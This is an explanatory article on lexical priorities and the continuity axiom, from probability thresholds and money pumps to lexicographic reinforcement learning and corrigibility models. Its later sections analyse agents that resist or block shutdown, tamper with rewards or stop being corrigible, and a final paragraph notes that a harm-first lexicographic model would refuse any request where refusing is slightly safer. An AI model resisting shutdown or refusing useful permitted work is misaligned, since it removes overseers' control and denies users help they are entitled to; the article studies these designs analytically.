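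This rule can lead the official to choose the worse option by the standard she puts first. In a second version of his example, the higher limit has a 0.1% chance of scoring −1,000 for safety, and the present limit has a 45% chance of scoring −2. The expected scores are −1 and −0.9, so the present limit is slightly safer on average. But if the official ignores the 0.1% chance, the higher limit seems perfectly safe, so she raises the limit.

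Lee-Stronach responds to the two-acts problem by arguing that a moral theory must first specify how to describe the possibilities. For example, it might describe them in terms of the risks to particular people, or the risk that anyone will be harmed. Once the description is fixed, the threshold gives only one verdict. This reply covers acts that the agent considers together, and Lee-Stronach treats sequences of choices separately.

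Whether an agent may perform both acts can depend on how the agent describes the possible outcomes. Each act carries a 9% risk of violating the requirement, and the 10% threshold corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The probability of no violation is 82.81%. The probability that only the first act violates the requirement is 8.19%, as is the probability that only the second does, and the probability that both do is 0.81%. Each of these three possibilities is less than a ninth as likely as no violation, so an agent who lists them separately ignores them all and performs both acts. An agent who groups them as "at least one violation" faces a probability of 17.19%, which is more than a ninth of 82.81%, and must not perform both.

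### Smith's abnormal risks

In *How to Model Lexical Priority* (*Ergo*, 2025), Martin Smith objects generally to probability thresholds on these grounds. He imagines a pile of ten million pills, ten of them poisoned and the rest painkillers. Someone picks one at random for a friend with a headache, and ignores outcomes with a probability below one in five million. Each poisoned pill has a one-in-ten-million chance of being picked, so if we list the poisoned pills separately, the person ignores them all. If we group them, the chance of poisoning is one in a million and counts. If we list all ten million pills separately, every outcome falls below the threshold, leaving nothing from which to calculate an expected utility. Lee-Stronach's odds prevent this last result, but Smith proves that in a rich enough set of possibilities, dividing outcomes more finely can always change which of them the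 agent ignores.

Smith keeps lexicographic utilities and lets agents ignore some risks, chosen by how abnormal they are. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a sound car would need one, such as a sudden loss of consciousness, whereas picking a poisoned pill at random from a pile would not, even if only one pill in a billion were poisoned. So one may drive to the pharmacy to buy a friend painkillers, but may not give the friend a pill from the pile. After setting aside sufficiently abnormal outcomes, the agent calculates lexicographic expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of the rest.

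The degree of abnormality of "A or B" is the lower of the degrees of A and B, because explaining either one is enough to explain "A or B". So dividing an outcome into parts can't make all the parts abnormal enough to ignore unless the whole already was. This also solves Huemer's two-acts problem. If a violation by each act alone would be abnormal enough to ignore, so would a violation by at least one of them, so the agent may perform both.

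But the same is true of a million acts. If every wrongful conviction by a careful court would need a special explanation, a legislator could ignore the possibility of wrongful convictions, even when some are almost certain to occur. Smith acknowledges that his theory can allow agents to ignore highly probable outcomes, and he finds this troubling. He suggests a stricter limit when the stakes are high but leaves a full answer for later work.

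Smith also uses abnormality to answer a common argument for continuity. Many people say they would refuse any gamble between winning $10 and dying, but would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill despite the small risk of death. Defenders of continuity infer that these people do accept such gambles. Smith replies that being hit by a car while crossing carefully would be abnormal, whereas losing a lottery would not, so someone can consistently cross the street and refuse the lottery.

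### Which axioms the replies keep

Lexicographic expected utility on its own violates continuity but satisfies independence. Adding a probability threshold violates independence as well. Suppose an agent ignores outcomes with a probability below 10% and prefers one candy bar to death. It must choose between a 9% chance of death and a 9% chance of one bar, with two bars otherwise. The agent treats both gambles as two bars for certain and is indifferent between them, but independence requires it to prefer the second. The same happens with Lee-Stronach's rule at odds of 1 to 9.

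The threshold does not restore continuity either. The agent will now accept a small risk of death for a second bar, but its preferences jump at 10%. If a risk of exactly 10% counts, a gamble with that risk of death and two bars otherwise is worse than one bar. But mixing that gamble with even the slightest chance of two bars for certain lowers the risk below 10% and makes the mixture better than one bar. If a risk of exactly 10% doesn't count, continuity fails in a similar way just above 10%.

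Under Smith's rule, preferences over gambles that depend on pure chance satisfy independence but violate continuity, as the candy-bar agent's do. But an agent that ignores the possibility of brake failure will be indifferent between dying and getting a headache if the brakes fail, which conflicts with independence.

Lee-Stronach also describes a model that keeps both axioms. The value of curing headaches approaches but never reaches 10 units, and saving a life is worth 10. No number of cured headaches is therefore worth as much as saving a life for certain, but a 1% chance of saving a life is worth only 0.1 units, and curing enough headaches is worth more than that. This is ordinary expected utility with a bounded lesser good, so the priority holds between sure outcomes but not under risk. Smith objects that such a model places different values on the wellbeing of different people, since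 each extra headache counts for less. The model still shows that continuity is compatible with lexical priorities among sure outcomes and rules them out only when they extend to every risk.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle of environmental law calls for measures against threats of serious damage even without full scientific certainty. Critics have called it incoherent as a decision rule. Bartha and DesRoches (2021), in *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities*, answer this charge with a two-place utility. The first place is −1 if a catastrophe occurs and 0 otherwise, and the second measures ordinary costs and benefits. The decision-maker therefore puts avoiding catastrophe first, as Chipman's investor does with ruin. The model satisfies every axiom of expected utility theory except continuity. Bartha and DesRoches defend it partly on practical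 grounds, because people facing a possible catastrophe have to act even though they may not know the probabilities well enough to calculate an ordinary expected utility.

Stefánsson, in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, accepts that the model may often work well in practice, but finds three unattractive possibilities in theory. Suppose a government considers a pandemic catastrophic if a certain number of patients need intensive care. If forgoing a lockdown carries any chance of reaching that number, no economic benefit can justify it. But a large enough benefit could justify risking a total one patient below that number, so a trivial difference in harm has extreme consequences.

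Making the boundary vague does not help. Each policy in a series could add one patient and enough economic benefit to seem better than the one before, until the last is clearly catastrophic and therefore worse than the first. The government's choices then form a cycle, unless at some step neither of two neighboring policies is permissible, which leaves the government paralyzed.

Stefánsson finds the same trilemma in thresholds for probability. Before the Large Hadron Collider began operating in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a black hole and destroy humanity. If their arguments raised the probability of this at all, then under the lexical model, the physicists would have had to abandon the experiment. If the physicists could ignore probabilities below some level, one more critic might have pushed the probability over it, and they would again have had to abandon the experiment.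 The objection also applies to Lee-Stronach's odds and to an earlier version of Smith's theory. Huemer's finite weights avoid it because, with them, a small increase in probability changes the strength of a reason only slightly.

### Gustafsson's pumps

Some arguments against violating continuity don't rely on judgments about particular moral cases. In an ordinary money pump, an agent pays for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson begins with a professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dean gives the professor contract A, then charges $20 for each swap, first for C, then for B, then for A again. The professor ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

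Gustafsson's argument for continuity uses two similar schemes, one for each form of violation. The Lexi-Pessimist Pump is aimed at agents like the one with the candy bars:

1. The agent prefers two bars to one, and prefers one bar to every gamble between two bars and death.
2. Since it prefers two bars to one by some margin, there is a fee small enough that two bars minus the fee are still better than one bar.
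3. By transitivity, two bars minus the fee are better than every gamble between two bars and death.
4. The agent starts with a gamble that brings death with a probability of one in a trillion and two bars otherwise. An exploiter offers two bars for certain in return for the fee, and the agent accepts. It would pay the same fee however small the risk was.

The Lexi-Optimist Pump works on agents who prefer any chance of the best outcome to the middle one. Pascal's believer, for example, prefers any chance of salvation to a dollar, and so also to fifty cents. If this person has fifty cents, an exploiter can sell them a one-in-a-trillion chance of salvation, or an even smaller one, for all of it. The exploiter almost certainly keeps the money and gives nothing in return.

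Neither agent suffers a sure loss, because the first gets a slightly lower risk of death and the second gets a slight chance of salvation. The usual principle, that rational agents don't pay for what they could have kept for free, therefore doesn't apply. Gustafsson needs a stronger one, the Principle of Limit Unexploitability, which forbids paying a fixed amount if one would be arbitrarily likely to end up with the same thing without paying by refusing every offer. He finds this principle compelling, but admits that it may be less plausible than the usual one, and calls his argument "almost" a money-pump argument.

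He uses a rule called Stochastic Leximin to show why the stronger principle is necessary. An agent who follows it compares lotteries first by the probability of the worst outcome, then by that of the second worst, and so on. With death, one bar and two bars as the only outcomes, this is exactly how the candy-bar agent chooses. The rule violates continuity but satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, and no exploiter can use it to produce a sure loss. An agent with such preferences who plans ahead follows a plan that it ranks at least as high as any other available at the start, so it never pays for something it could have had for free.

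The case against violating continuity is therefore weaker than the case against the professor's cyclic preferences. The professor clearly loses by the professor's own standards, whatever those contracts are worth. Whether the candy-bar agent wastes its money depends on how much a tiny reduction in the risk of death is worth. With the utilities of 2, 1 and −999,998 from the original example, an expected-utility maximizer would give up at most a millionth of a candy bar to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk, while the candy-bar agent would give up the whole second bar. This seems excessive to someone who thinks death is only finitely worse than losing a candy bar, which a believer in lexical priorities denies.

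Gustafsson largely concedes the point. He says that an agent who prefers one outcome to another by an infinite amount should presumably pay any finite sum for the slightest increase in the preferred outcome's probability. Infinite differences in preference may be what could justify such behavior, even though it seems fanatical. He concludes that the argument is compelling for agents who have no rationally permissible infinite differences in preference. For anyone else, it leaves open whether such differences are rational.

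Gustafsson does give a full money-pump argument for independence. Defenders of lexical priorities who adopt a threshold to avoid Huemer's first objection therefore give up independence, an axiom with stronger support than continuity.

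## AI agents modelled without the continuity axiom (from 2022)

Designers of AI agents face a similar choice between axioms when they specify an agent's goals. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize the total of a numerical signal called reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of such a signal. If that is right, one number per step can express any goal, even avoiding a catastrophe no matter what else must be given up.

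### The reward hypothesis

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out exactly what the hypothesis assumes. They treat a goal as a ranking of lotteries over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms give each history a utility. But that utility may not break down into rewards for single steps, because what a step adds might depend on everything that came before it. Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth axiom, under which putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a fixed discount γ(t) between 0 and 1. A ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if there is a reward r such that

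u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where t·h is the history that begins with t and continues with h.

A designer who uses a single reward assumes continuity. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that using a reward function forces the goal to obey all five axioms, whether or not they suit it. They doubt completeness, since some values may be incomparable, and independence, since it rules out some kinds of caution about risk. Doubts about continuity come mainly from work on AI safety.

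### The Safety First axiom

Shakerinava and colleagues consider an outcome D, such as a fatal accident, that is so bad that no reward justifies any chance of it. Their Safety First axiom says that if p and q are lotteries that cannot lead to D, then for every ε above 0,

q ≻ εD + (1 − ε)p.

This violates continuity just as the candy-bar agent's preferences do, with D in place of death. Shakerinava and colleagues keep continuity for lotteries that exclude D, so the agent still trades ordinary rewards against one another.

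Under these assumptions, utilities need only two components, as in the candy bar example. D has utility (−1, 0), and a safe outcome o has utility (0, u′(o)), where u′ is an ordinary utility function. In a task with many steps, any history that includes D also has utility (−1, 0), so a disaster cancels any utility the agent had gained before it.

Suppose a delivery robot must choose between two plans:

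| Plan | Risk of disaster | Reward if safe | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.010000 | 1 | (−0.010000, 0.99) |
| Fast | 0.010001 | 100 | (−0.010001, 98.9999) |

A robot that ranks plans by risk and uses rewards only to break ties will choose a slow plan over a faster one if the slow plan is safer by one part in a million. It maximizes a list of numbers rather than a single number, so it is not an expected-utility maximizer in the usual sense. We therefore cannot assume that every consistent agent will accept a small risk for a large enough reward.

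Most of the rest of the theory still holds without continuity. An ordinary problem with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, so it always prescribes the same action in the same state, and this policy is optimal from every starting state. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that this remains true for lexicographic rewards if future rewards are discounted at every place in the list. Their Safety First model does not meet that condition, because a later disaster counts as much as an earlier one. But if the task has a time limit, working backwards from the last step still gives a deterministic optimal policy, although the best action may depend on how much time is left.

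### Constrained problems

A more common way to build in safety is to maximize reward subject to a limit on risk. Suppose the limit is 1% and the agent has three plans. Plan A has no risk and a reward of 1, B has a risk of 1.5% and a reward of 10, and C has no risk and no reward. The agent prefers A to B because B exceeds the limit. But an even chance of B or C has a risk of only 0.75% and an expected reward of 5, so the agent prefers it to an even chance of A or C, which has an expected reward of 0.5. These preferences violate independence. Bowling and colleagues give an example of the same form.

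The agent does best by choosing at random, taking B with probability 2/3 and A otherwise. The risk is then exactly 1% and the expected reward is 7. Any further chance of B takes the risk over the limit and makes the plan worse than A, so continuity fails too. Shakerinava and colleagues note that, in general, an optimal policy for a constrained problem may have to randomize, and the best stationary policy may depend on where the agent starts. They attribute these differences from the lexicographic case to the failure of independence.

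Setting a limit on risk also requires the designer to know how safe the agent can be. If the limit is too strict, no policy satisfies it, and if it is too loose, the agent takes risks it could have avoided. A lexicographic agent doesn't require this knowledge, because it chooses the safest policy available.

### When one large weight is enough

Designers can often get the same choices from a single number. Multiply the first place by a weight W and add the second. If any two options that differ at the first level differ by at least δ, and the second-level values span a range of R, the sum ranks the options lexicographically whenever

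Wδ > R.

If the smallest difference is 10⁻⁶ and the range is 100, any weight above 10⁸ is large enough. For the robot's two plans, a weight above 98,009,900 is enough.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that every stationary deterministic policy is optimal for some single reward, but that no single reward can reproduce a lexicographic ranking of all policies, except in trivial cases such as two rewards that always agree. Because policies can randomize, differences in risk can be arbitrarily small, so no finite weight on risk is large enough to give every difference priority. Skalse and Abate consider the full ranking more important than the best policy, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy and must therefore rank imperfect ones correctly.

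The form of the penalty matters as well as its size. Suppose an agent gains x units of reward by breaking a rule to degree x. With a penalty of wx, any weight above 1 makes it obey the rule completely. With a penalty of wx², it breaks the rule to degree 1/(2w), which is never zero. In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result for self-driving cars that put safety rules before traffic laws and traffic laws before comfort. In their driving simulations, the weights that best reproduced this ranking were nearly equal in nine of eleven types of scenario, although engineers often use ratios such as 100:10:1. No set of weights remained valid throughout an episode, and a valid set typically lasted for only one sampling interval.

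*Lexicographic Descent* (2024) reduces its weights at different rates as the optimization proceeds, so that higher priorities increasingly dominate lower ones. Its convergence proof covers only the highest-priority rule.

The condition on W also explains why no finite series of refusals can prove that an agent violates continuity. Any such series has a smallest first-level difference and a finite range of second-level values, so an expected-utility maximizer with a large enough weight would have made all the same choices. But if an agent ever knowingly accepts extra risk for more reward, it does not give safety lexical priority.

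Some theorists consider an axiom harmless if no data could refute it. *The Model Theory of Falsification* (2022) discusses the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa's argument of this kind about separability, another technical axiom used to derive utility functions. Gilboa suggests that separability has no empirical content and is needed only to use a convenient model. Such an argument is less reassuring about continuity when the aim is to design an agent, because two agents that have behaved identically so far can behave differently when they face a smaller risk than any before.

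### Estimation errors and slack

A learning agent has to estimate risks and rewards from experience. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), for example, describes an agent that learns separate estimates of future norm violations and future reward, and minimizes violations first. Such estimates contain errors, so two equally risky actions will rarely have exactly equal risk estimates. A strictly lexicographic agent will then choose between them based on the error and ignore the reward.

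Designers therefore let agents ignore small differences in first-level value. In the algorithms of *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022), the agent keeps every action whose first-level value is within a tolerance τ of the best, then chooses among these by the second level. The agent learns a lexicographically optimal policy if τ is smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions, but designers generally cannot know that gap in advance. With two rewards and a larger tolerance, the policy's first-level value may be as much as τ/(1 − γ) below the best possible, where γ is the discount factor. If τ is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, that bound is 1, which guarantees nothing when the first level measures a probability of disaster. Small losses at the first level can add up over many steps, much as small risks do in Huemer's threshold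 problem.

Slack can also make choices inconsistent. Suppose the agent ignores differences in risk of up to 0.01 and has three plans:

| Plan | Risk | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.006 | 2 |
| C | 0.012 | 3 |

The agent prefers plan B to plan A and plan C to plan B, because the risks in each pair are close enough that it chooses by reward. But it prefers A to C, because their risks differ by 0.012. These preferences form a cycle, which exposes the agent to an ordinary money pump.

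Skalse and colleagues measure slack from the safest available plan. This avoids comparing plans in pairs, but it makes the agent's choice depend on which plans are available. When all three are available, A is the safest and only B is close enough to it, so the agent chooses B. If A becomes unavailable, B is the safest and C is within 0.01 of it, so the agent switches to C.

A fixed threshold, which treats every risk up to 0.01 as equally acceptable, gives the consistent ranking B, A, C, but it violates independence for the same reason that a constrained problem does. It also makes learning harder. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a state's value can no longer be calculated in the usual way from the values of the states that follow it. They found that existing algorithms could fail even at a task whose main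 objective was to reach a goal. They also report that an earlier method based on slack has a proof of convergence, but that the proof generally holds only when the slack is too small to be useful.

### Nayebi's five utilities

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks an AI assistant's priorities to make it corrigible, meaning that people can correct it or shut it down. The assistant has five separate utilities, or "heads", in descending order of priority: deferring to humans, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. In the basic model, it can act immediately, wait for approval or switch itself off. Nayebi proves that, with suitable gaps between the heads' weights, the optimal assistant always waits for approval and is truthful.

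This combination is a weighted sum of five numbers, so the assistant is an expected-utility maximizer that satisfies continuity, although Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic. The weights need not be large. Suppose task utility lies between −1 and 1, and every irreversible act incurs the maximum impact penalty of 1. Weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 then meet Nayebi's conditions. Acting without approval lowers the first head from 1 to −1, which lowers the weighted sum by 14, while truthfulness, impact and task utility together can change it by at most 13.

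This works because deference is all or nothing. When a head varies by degrees, the assistant can trade some of it for task utility. With the same weights, an act that makes the off switch one percentage point less likely to work loses only 0.05 units under the second head, which a modest gain at the task could outweigh.

Nayebi also proves that no single reward can make an agent corrigible across a certain class of problems. But the theorem assumes that catastrophes earn a positive reward and that tampering with the reward earns more than twice as much as anything legitimate. It therefore shows that such rewards are dangerous, not that a single number is inadequate, and Nayebi's own assistant maximizes a single number.

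For tasks with many steps, Nayebi's guarantee covers only very short-sighted agents. It requires three safety margins to exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. S is the sum of the weights, with the last weight multiplied by the limit on task utility. The margin for irreversible effects is smaller than the fourth weight, while S is more than four times that weight because the first three weights are larger. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means the assistant values the next step less than a ninth as much as the present one. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps for larger γ, but this also increases S.

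The guarantee also does not cover an agent that an attacker has altered. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever stop being corrigible, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

### Giving shutdown lexical priority

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue for a true lexical priority. They want an agent that never blocks a shutdown its user has ordered and never causes one the user has not ordered. They also assume that preferences about shutdown and preferences about tasks are independent, so the agent's utility is the sum of a bonus for obeying the shutdown instruction and the value of its tasks.

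The bonus must be greater than anything the agent could gain by disobeying. If disobedience can gain 10 units per task, a bonus of 100 is enough for nine tasks but not for eleven. An infinite bonus would make all obedient options equally good, so the agent would have no reason to do its tasks well. Hájek found the same defect in Pascal's Wager. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a two-place utility, with obedience first and the total value of the tasks second.

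The argument works only if the total value of the tasks has no limit. If there is a limit, a large enough finite bonus works, and the agent can satisfy continuity. The lexicographic version still has the advantage that designers don't need to know the limit.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend building the first level into the agent and letting it learn only the second from human preferences. If the training data do not record whether a person had ordered a shutdown, the agent will learn whichever response is more common. They also assume that people make mistakes only about the second level, because a shutdown instruction is easy to understand.

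In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the agent either shuts down or does not. If shutdown becomes a matter of probability, an agent with the same utility that is ordered to stay on will put the slightest reduction in the risk of a power cut before all its tasks. They recognize a similar problem with a rule against killing, which might forbid an agent from driving anywhere because any journey could cause a death. They consider shutdown easier to handle because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its effects, for example by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot.

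They also propose giving the system prompt, which contains a developer's instructions to a language model, lexical priority over user requests. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes a similar approach for medical and legal services, in which a model prefers whichever answer does better on the most important objective, regardless of the rest. If that objective is to minimize the probability of harm, the model must refuse every request where refusing is even slightly safer than answering, however useful the answer would be.
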